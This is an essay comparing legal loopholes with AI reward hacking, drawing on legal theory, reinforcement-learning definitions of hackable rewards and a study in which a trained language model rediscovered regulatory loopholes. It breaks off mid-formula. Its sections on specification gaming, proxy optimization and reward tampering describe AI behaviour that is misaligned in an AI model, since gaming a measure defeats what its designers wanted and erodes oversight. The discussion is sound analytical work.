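# Legal loopholes and hackable rewards: how the formal definitions compare

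## What is being compared: legal rules and reward functions

A legal loophole is an act that the law appears to permit but that seems to defeat the law's purpose. Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the measure its designers gave it but does badly at what they wanted. Several writers on AI treat the two as one phenomenon. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe companies looking for loopholes in the law and add that in AI "this abuse of loopholes is known as reward hacking or specification gaming". Legal theorists have formally defined loopholes and computer scientists have formally defined reward hacking, so we can test the claim by checking whether the definitions pick out the same acts.

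The argument for the claim is an analogy between a company and an AI system. The company's reward is profit, which lawbreaking can reduce through fines or closure. The company is meant to maximize profit while obeying the law, but it may instead find loopholes or break the law where nobody can detect it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a large team of lawyers engaged in legal tax avoidance. The law, however, distinguishes legal avoidance from undetected lawbreaking. The analogy also compares a company that tries to influence the legal process itself to an AI system that takes control of the mechanism issuing its rewards, which researchers call reward tampering.

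AI papers had begun using the word "loophole" some years earlier. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) defined reward hacking as an agent getting more reward than intended "by exploiting loopholes in the process determining the reward". *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) used "loopholes" as the everyday word for "technically legal violations of the spirit of the law", and objected that calling this "reward hacking" unfairly blames the agent for correctly optimizing a flawed function.

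*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent version of the comparison and includes an experiment. It argues that regulations are "structurally similar to reward functions" because both set measurable outcomes, thresholds and exceptions, and both leave part of the intent unstated. The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations whose loopholes the authorities later closed. They removed the later fixes from those 32, asked a language model for plans that would score well under the old rules, and trained the model on the scores, without telling it to look for loopholes. In one simulation, on airline tickets, a traveller earned one point for every dollar saved and fifty points for arriving. Among other things, the model proposed "hidden city" ticketing, in which the traveller buys a cheaper ticket to a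 farther city and gets off at the stopover. Across the 32 systems, its plans matched 61.25% of the removed fixes.

That is decent evidence that a search driven by reward finds real loopholes, but weaker evidence that legal loopholes and hackable rewards are the same phenomenon. Each simulated regulation came with a scoring rubric, so it was part of a reward system before the model saw it. Without the extra training, the same model already matched 53.75% of the fixes on the same sampling budget. News reports and policy papers had also described many of the loopholes, and the model may have read those documents. Whether the two concepts are the same depends on how each field defines its terms.

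### Rules, violations, gaps and loopholes

A rule attaches a consequence to an act or a situation. For example, "Whoever owns an asset owes tax on the income from it" is a rule. The purpose of a rule is the result its makers wanted it to bring about, which its wording need not mention. This differs from the actor's purpose, which is the person's reason for acting. A father may give his daughter shares because she needs an income or because her tax rate is low, but the purpose of the rule that taxes the income from them is the same in both cases.

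A violation is an act that breaks the rule as it stands. In tax law, the usual sign of a violation is concealment. *Overview/Definitions* (2021), part of the US Internal Revenue Service's handbook on fraud, uses this sign to distinguish tax avoidance from evasion. Someone who avoids tax "does not conceal or misrepresent" but arranges events to owe less within the law. Evasion involves an affirmative act of deceit, camouflage or concealment, and can be a crime.

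A gap is the absence of any rule. If a tax code listed wages, rent and interest as taxable, and its drafters never thought of royalties, a person living on royalties would owe nothing because no provision covered that income. A loophole in the stricter sense exists when a rule does cover the act and produces a definite result, such as permission or a lower tax bill, that seems to conflict with the law's purpose. Everyday speech and much writing on AI use "loophole" for both situations.

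Legal theorists disagree about what "sit badly" means. The common explanation is that a law's text does not match its purpose, but Katz (2010), in *A Theory of Loopholes*, rejects this explanation for most loopholes.

Sources define "evasion" and "avoidance" differently. Katz and Sandroni (2022), in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it*, list "evasion" among the less charitable names for open schemes that break no law, whereas the IRS reserves that word for fraud. The IRS uses "avoidance" for any lawful reduction of tax. *Avoidance Handling Process*, an internal manual of Britain's tax authority, HMRC, limits it to bending the rules for an advantage that Parliament never intended. Paying into a pension to get the tax relief is therefore avoidance under the IRS definition, but HMRC treats it as planning because Parliament meant people to do it.

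Not everyone agrees that the line between lawful and unlawful is sharp. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Tax Cheats, Dodgers, Avoiders, And Evaders*, economists generally see a sharp line, with even aggressive avoidance on the legal side, while tax practitioners see a grey area. Katz and Sandroni find the boundary between circumventing the law and ordinary legal planning just as fluid.

### Policies, rewards and proxies

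Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. In each situation, the agent takes an action, then arrives in a new situation and receives a number called the reward. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the choice can be random. Training searches for a policy that yields a high total reward on average.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, illustrate this with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy here is just a list of the rooms it cleans. If the rooms carry rewards of 1, 2 and 3, the policy "attic and kitchen" earns 1 + 3 = 4. In longer tasks the rewards arrive one after another, and the return from a single run is their discounted sum:

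r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. A policy can produce different runs because chance may affect what happens. The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return over those runs, weighted by how likely each one is. Any reward function therefore ranks all policies by their value.

People may give rewards directly, or a program called a reward function may compute them. Designers write some reward functions by hand and obtain others by training a second model to predict how people would rate a piece of behaviour. Either kind tends to be a substitute for the true reward, a numerical measure of what the designer wants, which is usually too hard to write down in full. The proxy reward is the substitute that the agent is trained on or told to maximize.

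Suppose the robot's owner values all three rooms equally but asks only for the attic to be cleaned. The true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are then 1, 1 and 1, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 0. A policy of cleaning only the attic earns 1 on both measures, while a policy of cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true measure. The proxy ranks the first policy higher, but the owner would prefer the second. Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable when they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders like this. Their best-known example from practice is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting bonus items and never follows the track.

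Bengio and colleagues describe how optimizing a proxy at first improves the goal it approximates, but beyond some point further gains on the proxy harm that goal. They retell a story, which they call apocryphal, about a nail factory that made tiny, useless nails when its quota was set by number and huge, useless ones when it was set by weight.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates cases caused by flawed rewards from those caused by badly constrained environments, where the scoring is reasonable but a glitch or omission in the simulated world lets the agent skip the challenge. Designers fix flawed rewards by changing what earns points, and they usually fix a badly constrained environment by repairing bugs or enforcing limits they had taken for granted. The distinction is fuzzy because the rewards and the environment together specify the task.

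### The asset example

One small tax case can carry both vocabularies. It is stylized: the numbers are round, and real tax codes are messier.

An asset yields 100 a year. Its holder pays tax at 40%, and a relative would pay 10%. The holder's option set, meaning the alternatives open at the moment of choice, contains three acts: keeping the asset and paying 40; giving it to the relative, who then pays 10; or keeping it, hiding the income and paying nothing unless caught. The expected penalty for hiding is 60. For example, the holder might have a one-in-two chance of being caught and then owe 120 in total, including back tax.

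| Act | Tax paid | Expected penalty | Family's net payoff | Score if the rule's purpose is to tax whoever controlled the asset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| Give | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Hide | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 |

Hiding is a violation, so the candidate loophole is giving, which is based on a real tax practice. Katz and Sandroni describe transferring income-producing assets as a fairly standard way to reduce tax. A taxpayer who signs over only the income usually still owes the tax on it, but one who gives away the asset itself shifts the tax to the new owner, who is typically in a lower bracket. They add that the transfer is permanent, though often of little consequence to the taxpayer.

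The example treats the family's wealth as shared, so the holder loses nothing by giving the asset away. It leaves out gift tax and the adviser's fee. It also assumes there is no recharacterization, which is when a court or tax authority later decides to treat a completed transaction as a different one.

The last column needs more justification than the others because it assumes that the rule is meant to tax whoever controlled the asset when the choice arose. That person is the holder in all three rows, so the rule fully achieves its purpose when it brings in 40, and the tax actually paid measures how much of that purpose is achieved. The score excludes penalties because counting them would give hiding a score of 60, higher than honest payment, and no legislature designs an income tax to encourage people to conceal their income.

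Two U.S. Supreme Court decisions give the assumption respectable support. In *Corliss v. Bowers* (1930), a man had set up a trust that paid its income to his wife, but he could revoke it. The Court held that he could be taxed on the income because "actual command over the property taxed" matters more in taxation than the fine points of legal title. In *Helvering v. Horst* (1940), a father who owned bonds detached the interest coupons shortly before they fell due and gave them to his son, who collected the money, $25,182.50 in 1934 alone. The Court taxed the father. It said the "dominant purpose of the revenue laws" is to tax income to those who earn it, or create the right to it, and who enjoy the benefit when it is paid.

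But the father in *Horst* had kept the bonds. The Court distinguished an earlier case, *Blair v. Commissioner*, in which the recipient owed the tax, because it read that case as a gift of the income-producing property itself. It compared the income in *Blair* to rent or crops collected after the owner has given away the lease or the farm. The "give" option in the example is a gift of the whole asset, so it resembles *Blair* more than *Horst*. The justices disagreed even about the coupons, and three of them thought that the son owned the coupons outright and the father owed nothing.

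Who should be taxed, and how much, depends on when control matters. If the rule is meant to tax the person who controlled the asset before the family rearranged its affairs, a payment of 10 is 30 too low. If it is meant to tax whoever controls the asset when the income arrives, the relative is the right taxpayer and 10 is the right amount. Keeping and giving would then serve the rule's purpose equally well, and only hiding would defeat it.

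Canada's legislature settled part of this question by statute. When a person transfers property to a spouse or common-law partner, or to certain relatives under 18, section 74.1 of the *Income Tax Act* treats the income from it as still belonging to the giver. *What are the attribution rules and why do they exist?*, a Canadian textbook chapter by Grewal, explains the provision with a case much like the asset example, in which a highly taxed father with $100,000 of interest income would like to move some of the investments to his young, unemployed children. Under the Canadian rule, giving the asset to a small child would cost the family 40 in tax, the same as keeping it. Where the statute has no such provision, the legislature may have overlooked the manoeuvre, or it may have been content to tax the new owner.

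## The view that a loophole is a mismatch between a rule and its purpose

The usual explanation of loopholes starts from the fact that rules are general. A legislature that wants only responsible people to drive cannot examine every citizen, so it picks a feature that tends to go with responsibility, such as being at least sixteen. The rule then wrongly excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and allows some irresponsible forty-year-olds to drive. On this view, loopholes come from the second kind of error, where a rule permits something that defeats its purpose.

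### How general rules miss their purposes

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) summarizes the theory of rules in Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules*. He treats a rule as a generalization that serves a "background justification", his term for the rule's purpose. The generalization is over-inclusive where it covers acts that do not harm the purpose, and under-inclusive where it misses acts that do. In one of his examples, a restaurant's "No dogs allowed" rule keeps out a well-behaved guide dog but does not cover bears or pigs. Better drafting would deal with these animals, but Schauer thinks even a rule that seems to fit its purpose perfectly may misfire in circumstances nobody could have imagined when writing it.

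A mismatch creates a loophole only if officials stick to the wording. A doorman who admits the guide dog and turns away the bear, because the point is to let people eat in peace, is using the sign as a rule of thumb. Schauer reserves the word "rule" for generalizations that officials treat as "entrenched", meaning that the wording gives them a reason to follow it even when the purpose points the other way. In *United States v. Locke*, a statute set a filing deadline of "before December 31", which Schauer considers an obvious drafting mistake. The plaintiffs filed on December 31, and the Supreme Court held that they had missed the deadline. An equally strict reading of the sign would allow the owner of the bear to bring it in.

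Sets make the account more precise. Let F be the acts that the law forbids and C the acts that defeat the law's purpose. Over-inclusion is F ∖ C, the forbidden acts that do no harm, such as bringing in the guide dog. Under-inclusion is the reverse:

C ∖ F = the acts that defeat the purpose, minus the acts that the law forbids

This second set is the loophole region, and it contains the bear. In the asset example, if the purpose is to tax whoever controlled the asset at the moment of choice, giving is the only act in the region, because the law already forbids hiding. If the purpose is to tax whoever controls the asset when the income arrives, the region is empty.

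F has to stand for the law's net result, after all exceptions. A tax relief that covers more people than its makers intended is an over-inclusive rule, but it makes the tax itself under-inclusive by removing too much from it.

This is the legal account that looks most like a proxy reward departing from a true reward, with the rule's wording as the proxy. One difference is that a reward function ranks acts, whereas a set only sorts them into two groups.

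### Normative and axiological gaps

In *Normative Systems* (1971), the Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin described more exactly what can go wrong in a body of rules. Rodríguez's *Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa* (1999) sets out their definitions and illustrates them with a problem from the Argentine Civil Code. Someone in possession of another person's land transfers it to a third person, and the owner wants it back. The question is whether the third person must return it.

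The analysis begins with the properties that matter to the question. The code used three: whether the person who transferred the land acted in good faith, whether the recipient did, and whether the recipient gave something in return. Each combination of present and absent properties is a case, and the 2³ = 8 cases form the universe of cases. The universe of solutions contains the possible answers, which are that returning the land is obligatory, forbidden or optional. A legal system links cases to solutions, and a case that it links to no solution is a normative gap. The code had one such gap, the case where both parties had acted in good faith and the recipient had given something in return.

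An axiological gap (from axiology, the theory of value) is a case that has a solution, but a bad one, because the lawmaker ignored a property that ought to count. A property is irrelevant in a legal system if two cases that differ only in that property have the same legal status. Whether it ought to be relevant is a value judgement, which Alchourrón and Bulygin call a hypothesis of relevance. Guastini (2008), in *Variaciones sobre temas de Carlos Alchourrón y Eugenio Bulygin*, calls the missing norm "differentiating" because it would treat the special case differently.

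Alchourrón and Bulygin discuss a German decision of 1927. The criminal code punished all abortions. A doctor had performed one to save the life of a woman whose pregnancy had made her suicidal, and the courts acquitted him. The courts said that the code had a gap and filled it by stretching an article on necessity that covered danger only to the person acting or to a relative. Alchourrón and Bulygin replied that no rule was missing, because the code covered the case and made the doctor guilty. In their view, the judges rejected that result because it took no account of the danger to the woman's life.

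A bad result counts as an axiological gap only if the lawmaker failed to weigh a property that ought to count. If the lawmaker weighed every such property and still chose an unjust solution, the law is defective but has no gap.

The restaurant rule shows both kinds of gap with two properties: whether the animal is a dog and whether it disturbs the other diners. Suppose the rule's purpose is to prevent disturbance. The fourth column adds a second rule, that whatever is not forbidden is permitted.

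| Case | Example | "No dogs allowed" alone | With the second rule added | Result that serves the purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, disturbs | Barking terrier | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Dog, does not disturb | Guide dog | Forbidden (axiological gap) | Forbidden (axiological gap) | Permitted |
| Not a dog, disturbs | Bear | No solution (normative gap) | Permitted (axiological gap) | Forbidden |
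| Not a dog, does not disturb | Goldfish in a bowl | No solution (normative gap) | Permitted | Permitted |

The rule treats the terrier and the guide dog alike, so disturbance is irrelevant in this system, although it should be relevant. Under a strict reading of the formal definition, the terrier would also be a gap, because the rule ignores disturbance there too. The table leaves the terrier out because the rule's solution for it is good, and Alchourrón and Bulygin's informal description of a gap requires a bad solution.

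Adding the second rule changes the bear case from one kind of gap to the other. Legal theorists call such a rule a closure rule, and they have argued about whether every legal system contains one. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen held that every system does. He thought that any conduct the law does not prohibit is "negatively permitted", so a court can always apply the law as a whole even when no single rule fits (Navarro 2018, *The Uncertain Limits of Law*). Alchourrón and Bulygin answered that "permitted" has two meanings. If it means that no rule forbids the act, Kelsen's principle is trivially true and gaps remain. If it means that some rule allows the act, the principle holds only for systems that contain a closure rule. The bear's owner has a right to come in only under the second meaning.

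Some critics doubt that anyone can identify even a normative gap without making a value judgement. Ricardo Caracciolo argued that calling an unregulated case a gap assumes that a lawmaker who dealt with one combination of properties ought to have dealt with the others. Rodríguez replies that "no rule here forbids it" is simply a true description of the system, though he agrees that the distinction between describing the system and judging it is very fine.

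Guastini objects that the kind of gap depends on how someone reads the text. He imagines a constitution under which the president may veto "laws". Read literally, the clause covers constitutional amendments, and a critic who objects to that can claim only an axiological gap. Another lawyer may argue that the veto exists to stop unconstitutional laws and that an amendment cannot be unconstitutional in its content, so "laws" must mean ordinary laws. On that reading, the constitution has no rule about vetoing amendments, so the gap is normative. If Guastini is right, F changes with the reading, so the legal text alone does not determine C ∖ F.

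### What turns an axiological gap into a loophole

A loophole resembles an axiological gap more than a normative one because the law does cover the case but leaves something out, so the result seems wrong. In the asset example, the rule taxes the owner whether or not the giver's family still enjoys the income. The Canadian attribution rule is a differentiating norm in Guastini's sense because it treats some gifts within the family differently from other gifts.

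Many axiological gaps, however, are not loopholes. The law was too harsh on the German doctor, and nobody would arrange to be in his position. Read literally, an old law of Bologna that severely punished anyone who shed blood in the streets would have been too harsh on a surgeon who opened the veins of someone who had fallen there. The jurist Pufendorf argued that the law did not apply to the surgeon. A rule has a loophole only where it is too lenient, which is why the set formula uses C ∖ F and leaves out F ∖ C.

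A loophole also requires a person who can bring the case about and gains by doing so. Alchourrón and Bulygin's definition describes cases, not people's choices, so these conditions must be added to it. Let O be the set of options open to a person. An act in O is then a loophole for that person if it lies in C ∖ F and leaves them better off than every option that is lawful and respects the purpose. In the asset example, the only lawful option that respects the purpose is keeping the asset. Giving it away leaves the family better off, so that act is a loophole. Hiding the income is not a loophole because it is illegal.

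### Why rule-makers accept the mismatch

The restaurant could remove the mismatch by replacing its sign with one that bans any animal that disturbs the diners, but it would lose most of what makes a rule useful. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* defines a rule as a prescription that is meant to promote an end or protect a right but "does not simply recite its objective". Lawyers call a prescription that does little more than recite its objective a standard. Montana, for instance, once required daytime drivers to be "reasonable and prudent", whereas a numerical speed limit is a rule that drivers can follow by checking the speedometer. Parchomovsky and Stein (2015), in *Catalogs*, point out that people can work out what a rule allows before they act, but a court or agency settles what a standard requires only afterwards.

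Schauer thinks lawyers often overstate the value of predictability, and he puts more weight on the mistakes officials make when free to depart from a rule. He considers a police officer who is sure that tapping a suspect's phone without a court order would prevent serious crimes. If the officer is right, the rule against doing so would produce a bad result. Schauer would still be reluctant to let the officer revise the rule, because other officers will be just as sure but wrong.

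Suppose 200 dogs arrive at the restaurant in a year, of which 10 are quiet guide dogs and 190 would disturb people. The blunt rule makes 10 mistakes, because it turns away the guide dogs. A doorman who judges each dog individually, and is wrong one time in ten, makes 20 mistakes, admitting 19 nuisances and turning away one guide dog. The blunt rule is better if all mistakes are equally bad. If turning away a guide dog is three times as bad as admitting a nuisance, the doorman's judgement is better, with a weighted total of 22 against 30 for the rule. Schauer accepts that the calculation will not always favour rules.

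Alexander and Sherwin (2001), in *The Rule of Rules*, build a general theory on this problem. Rules turn moral principles into concrete instructions, which reduces the error and controversy of everyone acting on their own judgement. People therefore have good reason to follow rules, but they also have good reason to break one when they believe it gives the wrong result. Alexander and Sherwin hold that nothing can close the gap between these reasons.

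An earlier essay, *The Gap* (Alexander, 1991), traced this mismatch to two kinds of fallibility. Rule-makers make mistakes but need their decisions to be final, and the people who follow rules do better with blunt instructions than with the principles behind them. The best possible rule can be one that leaves out a correct exception, because people would misapply the exception too often. The rule-maker can't solve this by writing "follow this rule unless the reasons against it are stronger", since that leaves everyone to decide for themselves again.

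Schauer's description of American law suggests a compromise, in which judges follow a rule unless they have a very strong reason not to. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York court refused to let a man inherit under the will of someone he had killed, although the rules on wills made no exception for killers. But *Riggs* was for a long time the minority view among American courts. Alexander replies that a presumption in favor of the rule only narrows the gap. If it takes a reason of weight 5 to set a rule aside, and the balance of reasons against the rule is only 3, the judge must still apply it even though it gives the wrong result. Courts would therefore close outrageous loopholes but leave mild ones open.

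The gap Alexander describes is wider than the mismatch in the set formula. He compares rules with what people have reason to do all things considered, while a loophole requires only a conflict with the purpose of the particular rule. He shows that a sensible legislature will knowingly leave some mismatch in place, but not that each instance is a loophole.

Another reason to leave mismatches alone concerns who has the power to correct them. Schauer notes that admitting a guide dog despite a no-dogs sign seems to claim less authority than extending the sign to bears and pigs. Closing a loophole usually resembles the second case, since it widens a prohibition rather than narrowing it. He adds that the apparent difference in authority depends on thinking it worse for officials to use power wrongly than to fail to use it.

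Courts sometimes widen prohibitions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses *Garner v. Burr* (1951), an English case about a farmer who fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and towed it along a road behind his tractor. The law prohibited using a "vehicle" without pneumatic tyres on a road. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision because the regulations were meant partly to protect road surfaces, which iron wheels were liable to damage.

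The appeal judges did not think they were extending the law. In their view the coop had always been a vehicle, so towing it belonged in F and was never a loophole. According to Timoshina and Kraevsky in *Law and Logic*, Alchourrón and Bulygin use a separate term, "gap of recognition", for cases where a judge cannot tell whether a vague word covers the facts. The judge resolves the gap by settling what the word means.

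### Under-inclusive rules that are not loopholes

Anyone who accepts the mismatch explanation, which Katz rejects for most loopholes, still has to explain why nobody sees a loophole in so many under-inclusive rules. For example, a thirty-year-old who drinks irresponsibly is not using a loophole in a ban on drinking under the age of 21 when he orders a whisky. In a review of *Playing by the Rules*, DeCew describes such a ban as under-inclusive because some older people cannot drink responsibly, and she reports that Schauer does not regard such rules as defective.

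The definition based on option sets wrongly counts this case as a loophole. The drinker can order the whisky, the law allows it, it defeats the purpose of the age limit, and he prefers it to lemonade, so it meets every condition. But the rule depends on age, and he did nothing to change his age. By contrast, a diner who is turned away with a barking terrier and comes back with a squealing pig has changed the feature the rule uses and left the disturbance as it was. Similarly, the holder in the asset example changes who owns the asset while the family goes on enjoying the income. "Can bring the case about" must therefore mean that the person can change the feature the rule uses without changing the feature that ought to count.

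With this correction, the account can also distinguish a loophole from an exemption the legislature intended. Suppose a law requires firms with fifty or more employees to report workplace injuries, and the legislature exempted smaller firms to spare them the paperwork. A firm with thirty employees that reports nothing is using the exemption as intended. If a firm with sixty employees splits into two companies of thirty and carries on as before, it has found a loophole in the same exemption.

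It is often hard to tell which results a legislature accepted. The account assumes that a rule has a discoverable purpose, which some theorists doubt. The word "gap" also suggests that the lawmaker overlooked something and would have decided differently after noticing it. Rodríguez warns that such claims are very hard to prove and that lawyers often use them to pass off their own values as the lawmaker's. He therefore distinguishes a criticism of the law by the speaker's own standards from an interpretation of the lawmaker's values, which is based on the lawmaker's other rules and can be true or false.

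Even the other rules can support opposite conclusions. The Canadian attribution rule, for example, does not mention adult children. A lawyer could cite it as evidence that the legislature objects to families moving income to members who pay less tax, which would make a gift to an adult child a loophole. Another lawyer could apply the maxim that to mention one thing is to exclude others, and conclude that the legislature considered gifts within the family and chose not to cover those to adult children.

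## The view that a loophole is different treatment of equivalent transactions

The two lawyers who draw opposite conclusions from the Canadian attribution rule disagree about what the legislature wanted, but they could still agree that, for a family that shares its money, a gift to an adult child changes only the tax bill. A second account of loopholes relies only on that kind of judgement. It defines a loophole as a difference in legal result between two transactions with the same substance, whatever the purpose of the rule. A transaction's substance is what it changes in the world, apart from its legal form.

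### Regulatory arbitrage

In finance, arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and immediately selling it where it is expensive. Regulatory arbitrage means choosing the legal form with the lightest rules when several are available for much the same deal. In *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, Murray (2026) traces the term to discussions of offshore finance and finds "scant agreement" on what it covers. Some writers use it for every kind of legal avoidance.

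Victor Fleischer, an American tax scholar, defined regulatory arbitrage more narrowly in his article *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010). In his definition, quoted in Pollman's *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits* (2019), the parties manipulate a deal's structure to exploit "a gap between the economic substance of a transaction and its regulatory treatment". His example is a company that would run most cheaply as a Delaware corporation but incorporates in Bermuda to save tax, though its business is the same in either place.

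The Bermuda company exploits a difference between two countries' laws. Annelise Riles calls exploiting such a difference "jurisdictional arbitrage" and uses "categorical arbitrage" for exploiting the line between two legal categories, often within one country. Pollman's example of Pandora fits the second term. The internet radio company bought a broadcast station to reclassify itself as a mixed business and pay lower music royalties.

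The idea is easy to state formally. Write x ~ y for "x and y are equivalent in substance", and T(x) for the legal result of x, such as the tax owed on it. A loophole exists when

x ~ y, but T(x) ≠ T(y)

If x and y are both in a person's option set and y gets better legal treatment, then y is the loophole for that person. In the asset example, keeping and giving are equivalent as long as the family shares its wealth, but T(keep) = 40 and T(give) = 10. Giving is therefore a loophole, regardless of whether the rule was meant to tax whoever had control before the gift or after it. Hiding the income is not a loophole, because a holder who hides it owes the same 40 as one who declares it.

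A legal system therefore has no loopholes if T depends only on substance. Pollman quotes Jordan Barry making this point in a response to Fleischer. Barry wrote that rules leave no gap to exploit if they accurately track the economic substance of transactions.

Fleischer's own example is not a case of perfect equivalence. The company would have chosen Delaware because incorporating there reduces agency costs, which are the losses owners suffer when managers serve themselves, so the move to Bermuda makes the business somewhat worse. The article's abstract, which TaxProf Blog's *Fleischer* (2010) reprints, allows for this by requiring only that the parties restructure the deal "without unduly altering" its economics. If k is the extra cost of using the second form, the switch pays when

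T(x) − T(y) > k

Tax lawyers call such costs frictions. The family in the asset example saves 30, so an adviser who charged 35 would make the gift pointless. A family with ten such assets would save 300 and still be 265 ahead after paying the same fee. This helps explain Fleischer's remark that rich and well-advised people escape burdens that others bear.

Fleischer lists five constraints: transaction costs, legal rules against avoidance, lawyers' concern for their reputations, their ethics, and the political capital a company uses to get a deal approved. Fleischer thought the reputational and ethical constraints were almost trivial in practice. Pollman adds that laws come in bundles, so a company that moves abroad for one favourable rule must also accept the country's other rules. It may also find it harder to hire skilled staff or raise money there.

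### A search for steps in after-tax profit

Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, turned this account into a computer program and tested it on the "Double Irish with the Dutch Sandwich", a scheme multinationals used from roughly 2000 to 2020 to avoid billions of dollars in tax. In a typical version, an American company that owned a patent or other intellectual property transferred the foreign rights to a subsidiary incorporated in Ireland but managed from Bermuda. Irish law treated the subsidiary as based where it was managed, so Ireland did not tax it, while American law treated it as based where it was incorporated. The subsidiary licensed the rights to a Dutch company, which licensed them to a second Irish company that dealt with customers.

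The second Irish company paid out most of its income as royalties, so it had little profit left to tax. The royalties went untaxed to the Netherlands under a European Union directive, then untaxed to Bermuda under Dutch law. The name comes from the two Irish companies and the Dutch one sandwiched between them.

In the program, a state is a list of facts about a group of companies: where each one is based, where its managers are, which company is its parent, what type of company it is, and who owns or rents the intellectual property. The three actions that change the state are creating a subsidiary, licensing the property and transferring its ownership. The researchers wrote the legal conditions for each action as logical rules. A plan is a sequence of actions that starts from a single American parent.

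Each plan ends with a tax return. A company earns a fixed revenue in any country where it operates and holds the rights: $700 million in the United States, $300 million in Germany, $100 million in the Netherlands and $30 million in Ireland. A company that licenses out the property collects 90% of the licensee's revenue, including what the licensee receives from its own licensees. If the German company rents from a Dutch one, which rents from an Irish company managed from Bermuda, $270 million of the German revenue goes to the Netherlands and $243 million of that continues to the Irish company. Where several tax reductions apply, the program takes the largest. The utility of a plan γ is

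u(γ) = p(γ) − φ(γ)

where p is the group's profit after tax and φ is the cost of setting up the structure.

The program sampled many plans, favoring short ones at first and gradually shifting to profitable ones, so that the sample included both ordinary and highly profitable structures. The researchers kept the plans that earned revenue in all four countries and sorted them by utility. They regarded these plans as economically equivalent because each group sells the same things to the same customers. If the tax laws treated equivalent plans alike, the sorted profits would form a nearly flat line, with small differences for set-up costs. The actual line had several steep drops, which divided the plans into four segments.

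Fratrič and colleagues then counted how often the tax returns in each segment relied on each law. Two Dutch provisions on the Netherlands' dealings with low-tax places such as Bermuda each appeared 2.9 times per plan in the most profitable segment, compared with 0.1 to 0.6 times in the others. The program had found the Dutch sandwich without any information about what the Dutch legislature intended.

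The researchers did not think the counts were enough to identify the Double Irish, although the British tradition of locating a company by where it is managed appeared more often in the top segment. To find the scheme, they labelled every plan above a profit threshold as avoidance and ran a second program to find rules of ownership, management and licensing that separated those plans from the rest. The strongest rules described an Irish company managed from Bermuda that rents its property to a Dutch company, which rents it on to the others. About five in six of the plans that the rules flagged were above the threshold. The study reports a sensitivity of 0.994 and a specificity of 0.670, but its combined score of 0.743 is correct only if those two figures were swapped. In that case, the rules missed about a third of the high-profit plans.

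The loophole recovered here was already known, and the model was small. It included only four countries that produced revenue, plus Bermuda as a tax haven. Revenues were fixed, so no structure could help or harm the business itself. The researchers selected and coded the laws by hand, including those the scheme relied on. They caution that the results come from a limited sample under one interpretation of the law.

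The flat-line test also has two weaknesses that a larger model would share. First, comparing segments can hardly expose a rule that nearly every plan uses. The American "check-the-box" rule, which lets many businesses choose whether to count as separate companies for tax, helped real multinationals keep royalties out of reach of American tax, but it appeared at least five times per plan in all four segments. Second, a step in the line does not always come from a loophole. If one country has a low tax rate, plans that collect royalties there will be more profitable, even if its legislature chose the rate to attract that business.

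### Which differences count as substance

The flat line shows unequal treatment only if the plans are equivalent, which the researchers assumed. They treated the place of management as a matter of form. But British case law going back to *De Beers v. Howe* (1906), from which they took one of their rules, uses the place of management to decide where a company resides. A judge following that case law could argue that a company run from Bermuda differs in substance from one run from Dublin.

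People often disagree about whether transactions are equivalent for the same reasons they disagree about the law. Uber classifies its drivers as non-employees, which spares it the cost of many labour and tax rules. Critics who call this arbitrage think the drivers do the same job as employees. Uber describes itself as a technology company that connects drivers with riders, so on its view driving for Uber differs in substance from employment and deserves different treatment. Calling the two equivalent therefore assumes an answer to the legal question of whether the drivers should be treated as employees.

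Under this account, choices that governments offer openly also count as loopholes. Two otherwise identical businesses can pay different amounts of tax because they made different choices on a form under the check-the-box rule. A saver can hold the same shares until the same age in a pension or in an ordinary account, and if the pension gets tax relief, it counts as a loophole. HMRC's reply is that Parliament intended the relief, but a defender of this account cannot give that reply because the account ignores the rule's purpose.

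Allowing approximate equivalence causes another problem. Suppose a country taxes gains at 40% on assets held for up to a year and at 20% on assets held for longer. Selling on day 365 and selling on day 366 are nearly the same transaction, so the formula would make every deadline a loophole. If one day never changes the substance, then day 1 is equivalent to day 2, day 2 to day 3, and so on, until a sale after a day is equivalent to a sale after a year. The legislature could then draw no distinction between short and long holdings. Requiring exact equivalence avoids this result, but it also excludes Fleischer's Bermuda company from the definition.

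Even when two transactions are plainly equivalent, the formula does not show which one the law treats wrongly. Canada could equalize keeping and giving by taxing both at 40 or both at 10. Under the mismatch account, the purpose of the rule shows whether 10 is too little or 40 too much. To argue that removing the high-profit plans would improve the law, Fratrič and colleagues also had to add a measure of social welfare and assume that welfare would be higher without those plans.

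### Equivalence by cash flow and risk

Finance offers a stricter criterion: two positions are equivalent if they pay the same amounts at the same times in every possible future. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, gives an example using options. The owner of a share worth $100 buys a put option, which is a right to sell the share for $100 at a later date. The owner also sells a call option, which gives someone else the right to buy it for $100 on that date. If the share is then worth S, the whole position is worth

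S + max(100 − S, 0) − max(S − 100, 0) = 100

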